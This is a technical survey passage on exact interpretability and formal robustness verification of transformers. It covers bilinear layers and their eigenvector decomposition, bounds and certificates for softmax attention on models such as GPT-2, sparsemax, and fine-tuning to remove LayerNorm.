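A researcher usually wants to explain one output direction, such as the score for the digit 5. That score is a weighted sum of the neurons, and the same weighted sum of their tables gives a single matrix Q. The score is then xᵀQx, a quadratic form in which the entry Q_ij determines how much the product of inputs i and j contributes. Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are equal, averaging Q_ij with Q_ji changes nothing and makes Q symmetric. Every symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors eᵢ of length 1 with real eigenvalues λᵢ, so

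xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (eᵢ·x)².

The layer's score is now a sum of separate terms, each of which depends on one pattern in the input.

The neuron (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) shows why this helps. Its weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so its table has rows (1, −1) and (1, −1). Averaging cancels the off-diagonal entries and leaves rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). The eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the neuron computes x₁² − x₂². The two inputs don't interact, even though both factors mix them.

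Sharkey contrasts this with an ordinary layer, whose output has the form m(x) ⊙ Wx. For ReLU, m(x) lists the on/off states as ones and zeros, so computing it requires the nonlinear step that needs explaining. In a bilinear layer, m(x) is Vx, a linear function of the input. Sharkey also writes the formula for a transformer with one attention layer and one bilinear layer as a sum over the paths information can take to the two readings, though the attention weights in that formula still come from softmax.

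### What the eigenvectors look like

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied the decomposition to trained networks, starting with classifiers with one bilinear layer. For handwritten digits, most eigenvalues were close to zero, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors often resembled pen strokes. For the digit 5, two of them detected the horizontal top stroke at different heights. Retraining from a different random start gave similar leading eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 (identical directions would give 1).

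In one test with a known answer, they trained a network to recognise images that resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. The decomposition produced one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector performed the required comparison. This works because the square in λ(e·x)² gives a pattern and its negative the same score. The same property can make an eigenvector harder to interpret, since one eigenvector can represent two unrelated patterns with opposite signs.

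The weights also revealed flaws in classifiers trained without added noise, whose eigenvectors focused on a few pixels near the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to build masks, without running the network, that caused misclassifications when added to images. So the eigenvectors describe something that the network uses.

Language models are harder because the output of a middle layer has no obvious directions to explain. Pearce and colleagues took directions from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to describe activations with a few active features. They tested transformers with 33 million, 162 million and 335 million parameters. When a feature was active, the value computed from one eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's actual value. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features.

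In the smallest model, one feature activates after words such as "not" and makes positive words more likely when the context is negative. Its matrix shows that it activates only when a negation and a negative sentiment occur together. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example.

The full decomposition is exact, but these language results are approximations. They also depend on the autoencoder, because the directions come from data even though the matrices come from the weights. In one model, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoder's error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15.

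### The cost of a bilinear layer

Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer language models of about 30 million parameters. After the same number of passes through the data, the final loss was 1.337 for bilinear layers, 1.332 for ReGLU and 1.321 for SwiGLU. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to match the bilinear model. With equal training time, the losses were almost the same, at 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.336 for SwiGLU, but a faster implementation of SwiGLU could restore its advantage.

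They also converted TinyLlama, an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model that uses SwiGLU. Its gate computes z/(1 + e^(−βz)) with β = 1. Setting β to 0 turns this into z/2, which is linear. They lowered β gradually over 120 million tokens, then continued training for another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than in a copy that received the same extra training with its gate intact, and the difference was still shrinking.

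Ge and colleagues saw much larger increases when they altered the gates of trained SwiGLU models, so further training seems to repair most of the damage. That training also changes the weights, so an explanation of the converted model doesn't necessarily apply to the original. No frontier developer is known to use bilinear layers, and 1.1 billion parameters is far below the size of current models.

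Other researchers have tried to get the benefits without changing the model. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) approximates ordinary feed-forward layers with quadratic functions, which have the same kind of eigenvectors as bilinear layers. The decomposition is exact only for the approximation. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) puts the products in the autoencoder instead, so that each feature is a quadratic function of the model's activations. A follow-up, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), reports that such features can capture curved, low-dimensional structures, but leaves testing the effect of removing a feature to future work. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) keeps the bilinear architecture and looks for ways to separate behaviours in the weights, so that suppressing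 one doesn't damage another. The field is still small, and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, discusses only three substantive works on interpretability.

### From one layer to many

The exact formula grows quickly when bilinear layers are stacked. Suppose a first layer computes p = x₁² − x₂² and q = x₁x₂, and a second computes (p + q)(p − q). The result is the degree-4 polynomial x₁⁴ − 3x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴. Each further layer doubles the degree, as with squared ReLU. A single matrix no longer holds the coefficients, and polynomials of degree 4 and above have no equally simple decomposition into perpendicular patterns.

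Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, avoid the large polynomial by decomposing the last layer first, then treating each of its eigenvectors as an output direction for the layer before. This worked on a two-layer digit classifier, where each digit typically had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue in the second layer. But a layer of width 300 has up to 300 eigenvectors per direction, so two layers give up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors for each digit. With six layers of width 512, the maximum is about 2 × 10^16. Pearce and colleagues think the full decomposition is unlikely to be useful for very large models or realistic models with attention.

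### Why an exact quadratic can still be hard to verify

Having an exact formula for a bilinear layer doesn't make every query about it easy. Consider the problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. For the list 3, 5, 7 and the total 8, let each x lie between 0 and 1 and compute

(3x₁ + 5x₂ + 7x₃ − 8)² + x₁(1 − x₁) + x₂(1 − x₂) + x₃(1 − x₃).

No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every x is 0 or 1 and the chosen numbers add up to 8, as 3 and 5 do. Each term is a product of two affine functions of the inputs, so one bilinear layer with four neurons and biases can compute the expression. Deciding whether its output is always above zero therefore also decides whether any numbers in the list add up to 8. That problem is NP-complete for lists of arbitrary length, so verification is NP-hard even for a single bilinear layer.

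ReLU queries can also be written in quadratic form, since y = max(0, z) exactly when y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. *(DNN)^2* (2026) uses constraints of this kind to express the verification of a ReLU network exactly as a quadratic problem. This problem is nonconvex and remains hard, so the paper studies relaxations of it.

The difficulty of maximizing xᵀQx depends heavily on the shape of the input set. If x can be any vector of length at most R, the maximum is simply λR² when Q's largest eigenvalue λ is positive, and 0 otherwise. The same reasoning bounds the error from ignoring small eigenvalues. If none of the ignored eigenvalues exceeds 0.01 in absolute value, omitting them changes the output by at most 0.01·R². Pearce and colleagues suggest that researchers could prove bounds on a layer's output by measuring the weights that an explanation leaves out.

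These bounds are sound but can be loose. RMSNorm with a learned scale of 1 produces vectors whose squared length is at most the number of entries, so at width 512 and with an eigenvalue of 0.6, the bound allows outputs up to about 307. A real input would reach that value only if it pointed entirely along one eigenvector.

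## Softmax attention

Three operations in an attention head are hard to analyze exactly: multiplying the queries by the keys, applying the softmax, and multiplying the resulting attention weights by the values. Some interpretability methods hold the attention weights fixed at what they are for one input, which makes the rest of the head linear, but the result is exact only at that input. A verifier has to cover a range of inputs, so it must let the queries, keys, attention weights and values all vary.

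Two papers differ on which part of an attention head is the main obstacle to verification. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) identifies the softmax as the obstacle and shows how to find its exact worst case when each score has a known range. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the softmax is the easy part and that the difficulty comes from multiplying queries by keys.

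### Bounding a head one part at a time

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) extended bound propagation to transformers. Its verifier bounds each operation separately. It bounds each product of a query entry and a key entry with one lower and one upper plane from the McCormick envelope, then adds these planes up to bound the attention score. It splits softmax into exponentials, a sum, a division and a multiplication, and puts linear bounds on each step. It then bounds the products of attention weights and values in the same way as the query-key products.

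Softmax exponentiates each score, so an error added to a score multiplies its exponential. In GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, each score is a sum of 64 products divided by √64 = 8. If every query and key entry can vary over an interval of width 0.2, the envelope is off by at most 0.2 × 0.2/4 = 0.01 per product, or 0.08 for the score, which changes the exponentiated score by up to about 8%. With intervals of width 1, the error in the score can reach 2, which changes the exponentiated score by a factor of 7.4.

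DeepT (Bonaert and colleagues, 2021) tracks some of the dependence between quantities by writing each one as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared noise terms between −1 and 1. For example, if a query entry is 1 + 0.1e and a key entry is 1 − 0.1e, their product is 1 − 0.01e², which lies between 0.99 and 1. Interval arithmetic would give 0.81 to 1.21. But DeepT's format cannot represent e², so it replaces the squared term with a new, independent noise term and loses some of the dependence. According to Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, DeepT was considerably faster than the 2020 method but did not prove more.

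Dennis Wei and colleagues improved the middle step in 2023 with convex bounds on the softmax as a whole, and the auto_LiRPA library now uses them. These bounds enclose each softmax weight without accounting for how later layers use it.

### Vertex-Softmax

Rezazadeh and Davoodi bound the quantity that the verifier actually needs. Suppose it already has an interval for each of K scores. It also has a coefficient c for each token, which is a lower bound on that token's value after accounting for how later layers use it. The task is to find the smallest possible value of c₁a₁ + … + c_K a_K, where the a's are the softmax weights. If y stands for an exponentiated score, this quantity is

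(c₁y₁ + … + c_K y_K)/(y₁ + … + y_K),

and each y can vary independently within its own interval.

Some corner of the box attains the minimum. With every y fixed except yᵢ, the expression becomes (cᵢyᵢ + A)/(yᵢ + D), where A and D collect the other terms. Its derivative is (cᵢD − A)/(yᵢ + D)², whose sign doesn't depend on yᵢ. The expression is therefore monotonic in yᵢ, and its value at one end of the interval is at least as small as at any point inside. Moving each y in turn to its better end leads to a corner without increasing the expression.

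A box with K scores has 2^K corners, but sorting the coefficients leaves only K + 1 to check. If ρ is the minimum, the sum of (c − ρ)y over all tokens is zero at the best corner and never negative in the box. The terms vary independently, so each must be as small as possible at that corner. This puts y at its upper end when c is less than ρ and at its lower end when c is greater than ρ (if they are equal, either end works). Although ρ is unknown in advance, the tokens at their upper ends must be the ones with the smallest coefficients. The verifier can therefore sort the tokens from smallest coefficient to largest and check the corner with no scores raised, then the one with the first raised, then the first two, and so on up to all K.

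For example, take c = (−1, 0.5, 2) and let every exponentiated score lie between 1 and 2, so that the scores themselves lie between 0 and 0.693. The four candidates are:

| Exponentiated scores | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.5/3 = 0.5 |
| (2, 1, 1) | 0.5/4 = 0.125 |
| (2, 2, 1) | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 3/6 = 0.5 |

The minimum is 0.125, and simpler bounds are looser. Each softmax weight lies between 1/(1 + 2 + 2) = 0.2 and 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5, so treating the weights as independent gives a lower bound of −0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 raises the bound to 0.05.

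No sound method can compute a tighter bound than Vertex-Softmax from the coefficients and score intervals alone, because the scores might take the values at the corner that gives this bound. After sorting, running totals keep the computation time proportional to K, and the solver took under 5 milliseconds for 128 tokens.

### What the exact softmax bound gains

Rezazadeh and Davoodi built this calculation into a verifier called Vertex-CROWN. They compared it with CROWN, the standard form of bound propagation without adjustable slopes, on small attention models that classify handwritten digits and treat patches of each image as tokens. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images for which each verifier proved that changing every pixel by up to ε can't alter the classification.

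| Task | Tokens | ε | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8 | 91.6 |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3 | 77.8 |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 26.0 |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5 | 92.5 |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The improvement is large for the two-digit task. But with ten digits, a proof has to rule out nine wrong answers, and Vertex-CROWN still certified only 1.2% of images at ε = 0.03. On one set of synthetic attention blocks, it certified 62.5% of cases, while α-CROWN and a branch-and-bound verifier each certified 50%. Vertex-CROWN took 0.03 seconds per case, α-CROWN took 1.5 seconds, and branch and bound took 268 seconds. On another block with a residual connection, α-CROWN certified 41.0% and Vertex-CROWN certified 33.7%, but Vertex-CROWN did better at a larger ε.

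Adding a feed-forward layer after the attention reduced the benefit. For these models, Rezazadeh and Davoodi computed both the CROWN and Vertex-CROWN bounds and kept the better one for each wrong answer. On photographs of clothing at ε = 0.02, this raised the certified share of all test images from 5.6% to 14.0%, although the model classified 70.8% of them correctly. Each model has a single block and no layer normalization.

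Most of the remaining error comes from outside the softmax. In a test small enough to search on a fine grid, the final bound was 0.205 too low on average, of which 0.157 came from loose bounds on the values and 0.048 from treating the scores as independent. In another test, relaxing a ReLU layer after the attention added 0.625 of error. The softmax calculation took about 0.02% of the running time, and computing the intervals and coefficients it needs took nearly all the rest.

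### Why the query matters

Ataei studies the problem of maximizing a weighted sum of the outputs of a single attention head with fixed weights, where the input vectors can vary within given sets. This problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens and constant value vectors, if the token vectors can vary in boxes and one of the tokens supplies the query.

In that case the output rises with the score between the two tokens, so the largest score gives the largest output. The score is uᵀQw, where the vectors u and w describe the two tokens and Q is a matrix. It is linear in u when w is fixed and linear in w when u is fixed, so the maximum again lies at a corner, where every entry of u and w is 1 or −1. But no sorting rule leaves only a few corners to check. For a suitable Q, the signs in one vector divide the nodes of a graph into two groups, and the largest score determines the maximum number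 of edges that can run between the groups. Finding that number is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

Approximate answers can also be hard to compute. Ataei proves that, unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions, no fast method can always bound the output to within 1/200 of its range when the score varies by between 1.12 and 2. Both theorems assume that the tokens vary within boxes. If two tokens instead vary within balls around zero and their values are constant, the worst case is easy to compute. Ataei leaves open how hard the problem is for balls when there are more tokens or the values vary.

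A fixed query removes the difficulty, because each score then depends on only one varying token. To determine whether the output can reach a threshold λ, a verifier can check whether the sum of (v − λ)e^s over all tokens can reach zero, where s is a token's score and v is its value. Each term depends on only one varying token, so the verifier can maximize the terms separately. The proof of Vertex-Softmax uses the same rearrangement, but here a token's score and value can vary together.

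Suppose one token has score x and value 1 − x, with x between −0.1 and 0.1, and a second token has score 0 and value 0. The attention output exceeds a threshold λ when the sum e^x(1 − x − λ) − λ is positive. For the thresholds tried here, the sum is largest at x = −0.1, where it equals 0.043 for λ = 0.5 and −0.052 for λ = 0.55. The output can therefore exceed 0.5 but can't reach 0.55. Trying more thresholds between these two gives a maximum of about 0.523. On GPT-2 small, this kind of calculation took a median of 0.13 seconds per head and input.

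A verifier can also handle a short list of possible words at each position. If each of 20 tokens has ten possible vectors, there are 10^20 combinations, but the verifier needs to solve only ten easy problems, one for each possible vector of the query token. This applies directly to word substitutions only in the first layer. In later layers, each token's vector also depends on the other words, so a short list per position no longer covers all the possibilities.

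### First- and second-order accuracy

The two-token example also shows that score intervals leave out the link between a token's value and its weight. The largest output, 0.523, occurs at x = −0.1, where the first token has its highest value but its lowest weight. A verifier with separate ranges for value and weight has to combine the highest value, 1.1, with the highest weight, 0.525, and gets 0.577. That is 0.055 too high, which is more than the width of the output's entire range, from 0.472 to 0.523.

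Making the perturbation smaller barely reduces the bound's relative error. If x varies only between −0.01 and 0.01, the bound is 0.00505 too high and the output's range is 0.005. Ataei calls a bound first-order if its error shrinks in proportion to the size of the perturbation. The output's range shrinks at the same rate, so the relative error stays roughly constant. The error of a second-order bound shrinks with the square of the perturbation, so a perturbation ten times smaller gives a relative error about ten times smaller. Ataei proves on a similar example that no bound computed only from score intervals and value ranges, including Vertex-Softmax's, can be better than first-order.

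A second-order bound has to connect the scores to the values. Ataei's certificate does this by adding a variable for each product, such as a token's weight times the change in its vector. It arranges these variables in a matrix and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. Every matrix built from real inputs satisfies this condition, so the bound is sound.

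The softmax is easy to handle in this formulation. Each attention weight is e^t, where t is the token's score minus the logarithm of the sum of all exponentiated scores. The region above the exponential curve is convex, so the solver can represent the lower bound on the weight exactly. The upper bound is a secant, whose error shrinks with the square of the interval's width, as it does for GELU.

Bound propagation loses accuracy by treating operations separately. For a point (x, y) in a circle of radius 1, x² and y² can each reach 1, so bounding them one at a time gives x² + y² ≤ 2. The true maximum is 1, because they can't both reach 1 at the same point. In d dimensions, the bound is d times the true maximum. Ataei proves that adjusting the slopes of the linear bounds, as α-CROWN does, can't remove this kind of error within a single layer of operations.

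### Results on GPT-2

Ataei tested the certificates on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with five short prompts. The perturbed inputs stayed within balls around the normalized vectors that each head takes as input, with the radius given as a percentage of the vector's length. The table shows the median error of each bound, as a percentage of the output's range, for a query that attends to five tokens.

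| Query | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | First-order certificate | Second-order certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 17.2 | 0.4 |
| Fixed | 2% | 25.5 | 19.9 | 21.5 | 4.8 |
| Varying | 0.1% | 8.3 | 7.2 | 20.5 | 0.9 |
| Varying | 1% | 217 | 172 | 26.9 | 9.8 |

The second-order certificate was tighter than both forms of bound propagation in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Its error shrank with the square of the radius, as predicted. The errors of CROWN and α-CROWN shrank at roughly the same rate, but from a much higher level. Ataei measured the errors against the exact worst case when the query was fixed. When the query varied, he measured them against the worst input that a search could find, so the true errors there may be slightly smaller.

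The certificate is more precise than CROWN but takes much longer to compute. With a varying query, CROWN took at most 0.02 seconds per case, while the certificate took a median of 22 seconds, rising to 382 seconds at 13 tokens. GPT-2's scores are also so sensitive that the certificate reaches its best accuracy only for perturbations below about 0.4% of a vector's length. Splitting the range of a score helps with larger perturbations. On one prompt, at a radius of 1%, splitting with 24 solves per head reduced the median gap between the certificate and the best input found from 8.7% to 2.0% of the output's range.

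All of these bounds apply to a single head. They cover perturbations of the head's input vectors, but not how far a change to the prompt could move those vectors.

### Weighing the two diagnoses

Rezazadeh and Davoodi explain why existing verifiers are imprecise, while Ataei's theorems limit what any fast verifier can achieve. Their mathematical results are consistent, and Ataei also derives the sorting rule for scores in a box, treating it as evidence that the softmax is computationally easy. But Vertex-Softmax takes score intervals as input, and computing the tightest interval for a score is the NP-hard part of the problem.

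The experiments suggest that both obstacles matter, the products more for small perturbations and the softmax bound more for large ones. When the scores can vary widely, a poor softmax bound can account for most of a verifier's error, and replacing it gives large gains. Like Vertex-Softmax, Ataei's first-order certificate bounds the attention weights carefully but separates them from the values. On GPT-2 with a varying query, it was worse than CROWN at a radius of 0.1% and eight times better at 1%. Vertex-CROWN showed the same pattern on the clothing images, where adding it to CROWN improved the bound for 31% of images at ε = 0.01 and for 99.7% at ε = 0.02.

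Ataei's diagnosis needs refining because an attention head contains two kinds of product. Multiplying queries by keys makes the exact problem hard. But in the two-token example the query is fixed, and the error comes from separating the attention weights from the values they multiply. A verifier that handled only the query-key product well would still have this error.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* uses a verifier that represents quantities as polynomials in shared noise terms, so it can keep the e² in the query-key product that DeepT has to replace. The attention scores are therefore exact in a first layer with no normalization before the product. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the verifier can prove which token receives the most attention by comparing them directly. On a small model, the share of cases it proved was on average about 28 percentage points higher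 than CROWN's, and an attack found counterexamples to nearly all the cases it could not prove. The results for deeper layers are weaker than proofs because they rely on an error estimate from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor.

### Better planes for the products

Two other verifiers from 2026 improve the bounds on products while still using bound propagation. The McCormick envelope has two lower planes, but *Robustness Verification for Transformers* always uses the same one. In the earlier example with lower planes −g and 2v + g − 2, the first is exact where g = 0 or v = −1, and the second where g = 2 or v = 1. Any weighted average of the two is also a valid bound, such as v − 1 for an equal mix. All of these planes are 1 below the true product when averaged over the box, so average error can't be used to choose between them.

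Huang and colleagues used gradient descent to set the mix for each product so as to tighten the final bound. They tested small text classifiers with one to three attention layers and measured how far one word's vector could move before the proof failed. For three-layer models, the average distance rose by 9% on restaurant and business reviews and by 3% on film reviews. The new method took up to 100 seconds per query, compared with 21 for the old one. They also tried planes that touch a curved bound on the product, but these usually worked less well than mixing.

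Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, derive the same planes differently. The higher of two lower planes L₁ and L₂ is L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁). Replacing this ReLU with its usual lower bound, a line through the origin with slope α between 0 and 1, gives (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂, the mix that Huang and colleagues use. The ReLU form lets verifiers use existing techniques for choosing α, but it doesn't make the product piecewise linear. At the centre of the box in the example, both planes are 1 below the product, so even an exact treatment of the ReLU would leave that error.

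Liu and colleagues ran 1,400 verification tasks on ten models. Optimizing α made little difference in one-layer models, but in six-layer models it certified perturbations up to 3.6 times as large as the 2020 method could. Tighter ranges in one layer tighten the bounds in every later layer, which probably explains why the benefit grows with depth. All ten models use ReLU in their feed-forward layers. Two are versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model, and the other eight use a simplified normalization that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GenBaB can also split the products in attention, but in the vision transformers it was tested on, this added little beyond splitting the ReLUs.

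### Sparsemax

A designer can avoid the exponentials by replacing softmax with sparsemax, which André Martins and Ramón Astudillo introduced in 2016. Sparsemax gives a token with score s the weight max(0, s − τ), where τ is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. For the scores 1, 0.5 and −1, τ is 0.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, whereas softmax would give every token a positive weight.

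Sparsemax is piecewise linear in the scores. As long as the same tokens have positive weights, τ is the sum of their scores minus 1, divided by the number of those tokens, so each weight is an affine function of the scores. A verifier can therefore encode sparsemax exactly, with a binary variable for each token that indicates whether its weight is positive, much as it does for ReLU.

But the head still multiplies queries by keys, so the scores are quadratic functions of its input. On each piece the weights are quadratic too, and multiplying them by the values makes the output cubic. The boundaries between pieces are generally curved. Liao and colleagues verified sparsemax transformers exactly in 2023, but as Rezazadeh and Davoodi note, this took a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints, which is harder to solve than the linear kind used for ReLU networks.

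Ataei's hardness argument also applies to sparsemax. When two tokens' scores differ by less than 1, sparsemax gives the first token a weight of (1 + s₁ − s₂)/2. The output still rises with the score, so maximizing the output solves the maximum-cut problem.

A transformer that uses sparsemax, RMSNorm and either ReLU or squared ReLU contains no exponentials, so Tarski's algorithm can in principle decide any query about its behavior on inputs of a fixed length. Replacing softmax with sparsemax in a trained model would change its outputs, so developers would need to train or fine-tune with sparsemax, as researchers have done at the scale of GPT-2.

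## Layer normalization

Normalization layers create another obstacle for exact methods, because their divisor depends on the whole of a token's vector.

### Why the divisor doesn't fold into the weights

Batch normalization, an older technique from image networks, also subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. But it computes them over a batch of examples, separately for each entry of the vectors, and after training it uses fixed, stored values. If the stored mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, the layer computes (x − 2)/4. If the next layer multiplies by 3, the two steps compute 0.75x − 1.5, so a developer can write these numbers into the next layer and delete the normalization. The vision transformers in the verification competition benefit from this. But Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that language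 models perform worse with batch normalization because the statistics in training and in use differ.

*GLF-Q* (2026) shows how to fold most of LayerNorm into other layers too. Subtracting the mean is multiplication by a fixed matrix, which can be folded into the earlier layers that write to the token's vector. The learned scale and offset can be folded into the layer that follows. Only the division by the root mean square remains. RMSNorm, which *Bug or Feature²* (2026) finds in most open-weight language models released after 2023, contains the same division.

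Suppose two components write a = (1, 1) and b = (0, 6) to the same token, which sum to (1, 7). The mean square is 25, so RMSNorm divides by 5 and returns (0.2, 1.4). If the model's score for some word is the sum of the two entries, the score is 1.6. Without b, the divisor would be 1 and the score would be 2. Without a, the score would be 1.41. So a adds 0.19 to the score and b subtracts 0.4, and these effects don't add up to 1.6. Without normalization, the contributions would be 2 and 6, which add up to the score of 8.

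Component b also changes the first entry of the output from 1 to 0.2, even though it never writes to that entry. Attention and feed-forward layers all read normalized vectors, so almost every component affects almost every later one through the divisor.

### Bounding the division

A verifier can break RMSNorm into five steps: square the entries, average them, take the square root, take its reciprocal, and multiply each original entry by the result. The first four steps use only sums and one-variable curves, and secants and tangents can enclose the curves. The last step multiplies two varying quantities. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* handles quotients the same way, bounding 1/y first and then the product of x and 1/y.

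The reciprocal causes the most trouble because it is steep near zero. On an interval from l to u, the secant lies above 1/y by up to (1/√l − 1/√u)². If a vector has two entries, each between 0.5 and 1.5, the divisor lies in the same range and the secant is off by at most 0.36. If the entries range from 0.1 to 1.9, so does the divisor, and the error can reach 5.9. Interval arithmetic then gives an upper bound of 1.9/0.1 = 19 for each normalized entry, although the true maximum is 1.41. The bound combines the largest entry with the smallest divisor, which can't occur together because a large entry makes the divisor large.

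If the interval for every entry contains zero, the lower bound on the divisor falls to √ε. With ε = 0.00001, a common choice, its reciprocal can be as large as about 316. One loose layer can therefore make the bounds in all later layers useless.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* bounds the output of LayerNorm for any input. Before the learned scale and offset, the d entries of the output sum to zero and their squares sum to at most d. If one entry is z, the other d − 1 must sum to −z, so their squares sum to at least z²/(d − 1). Adding z² gives a total of at least z²d/(d − 1), which cannot exceed d, so |z| ≤ √(d − 1). In GPT-2 Small, where d is 768, no entry can exceed 27.7 in magnitude, regardless of the size of the perturbation or the depth of the layer.

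This bound is still weak, since a typical entry has a magnitude of about 1. It also ignores how the entries constrain each other. If one is 27.7, all the others must be close to zero. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes the full set of possible outputs as an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on the learned parameters. A verifier that tracks a separate interval for each entry can't use that shape.

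*Robustness Verification for Transformers* removed layer normalization's division by the standard deviation from the models it tested, because the division loosened the bounds. GPT-2 applies layer normalization before the query-key product, so even the polynomial method in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* no longer represents first-layer attention scores exactly and needs an error term.

### Freezing the scale

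Interpretability researchers usually record the divisor from an ordinary run and treat it as a constant. In the example the divisor is 5, so a contributes 2/5 = 0.4 and b contributes 6/5 = 1.2. These add up to the actual score of 1.6, so the decomposition is exact at that input. But b's contribution is positive even though removing b would raise the score.

The calculation is called direct logit attribution when it is applied to a language model's final scores, or logits. Baroni and colleagues compared it with the direct effect, which they measured by subtracting a component's output from the final vector and recomputing the divisor. They made this comparison for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the score of the correct next token. The average difference was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to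 66%.

Frozen attribution remains a valid way to divide up a score the model has already produced. The error matters when someone uses the attribution to predict the effect of removing a head, which is a common reason for computing it.

### Removing the division

If the divisor were constant, frozen attribution would be exact for every input. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) observed that the standard deviation of a token's vector varies little, except for the first token and end-of-text markers, and so tried replacing it with an average. Doing this in every layer of GPT-2 Small at once broke the model beyond repair, but doing it one layer at a time, with some fine-tuning after each change, worked.

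Baroni and colleagues extended this method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. Each replacement layer computes γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ̄ + β, where σ̄ is the average standard deviation at the moment of replacement. The layer is affine, so it can be folded into the neighbouring weights. For GPT-2 Small, fine-tuning takes 300 steps of about half a million tokens each. The first replacement comes at step 20, and others follow every two or three steps. The normalizations before the feed-forward layers are replaced first, then those before the queries and keys, then those before the values, and the final one at step 104.

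They also add an auxiliary loss that grows with the squared difference between each token's standard deviation and a batch average. This loss trains the model to keep its vectors similar in size, which makes a constant divisor less harmful. An earlier version without the auxiliary loss worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models.

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, remove the normalization layers together but gradually. Each layer outputs g times the normalized vector plus 1 − g times a version with a fixed scale, and g falls smoothly from 1 to 0. They prefer to keep the final normalization because, without it, a model can reduce its loss just by making the last vector longer whenever the correct word already has the highest score, so the scores keep growing during training. Their penalty counters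 this by holding the vector's size near a fixed target.

The table gives the loss on held-out web text after fine-tuning. An increase of 0.025 means the model assigns about 2.5% less probability to the correct next token, in geometric mean.

| Model | LayerNorm kept | All removed, one at a time (Baroni and colleagues) | All but the last removed (Kanavalau and colleagues) | All removed together (Kanavalau and colleagues) |
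|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

Removing layer normalization increases the loss slightly, and longer fine-tuning didn't eliminate the increase in Baroni and colleagues' experiments. Heimersheim estimated that a loss increase of 0.05 in GPT-2 Small was equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

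Removing LayerNorm reduced the error of direct logit attribution to 0%, as it must when the divisor is constant. On 480 prompts, it didn't make attribution patching more accurate for GPT-2 Small. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an internal vector in one prompt with the corresponding vector from another. Its errors, which many researchers had blamed on LayerNorm, therefore probably come from attention and the activation functions.

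### Overconfidence and rare text

The altered models are overconfident, partly because removing layer normalization disables "confidence neurons" in the last feed-forward layer. These neurons have large output weights but affect all the scores about equally, which barely changes the probabilities. They reduce the model's confidence mainly by enlarging the vector and therefore the divisor, which shrinks the differences between scores. This can't happen when the divisor is constant. In GPT-2 Medium, disabling the three strongest confidence neurons raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the altered model.

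The failures are much worse on rare text. On The Pile, a varied collection of documents, the altered GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. The medians were close, at 1.09 and 1.01. Three of the 10,000 samples caused nearly all the difference. They contained characters such as form feeds and tabs that never appeared in the fine-tuning data, and the loss on a single token reached 5 million.

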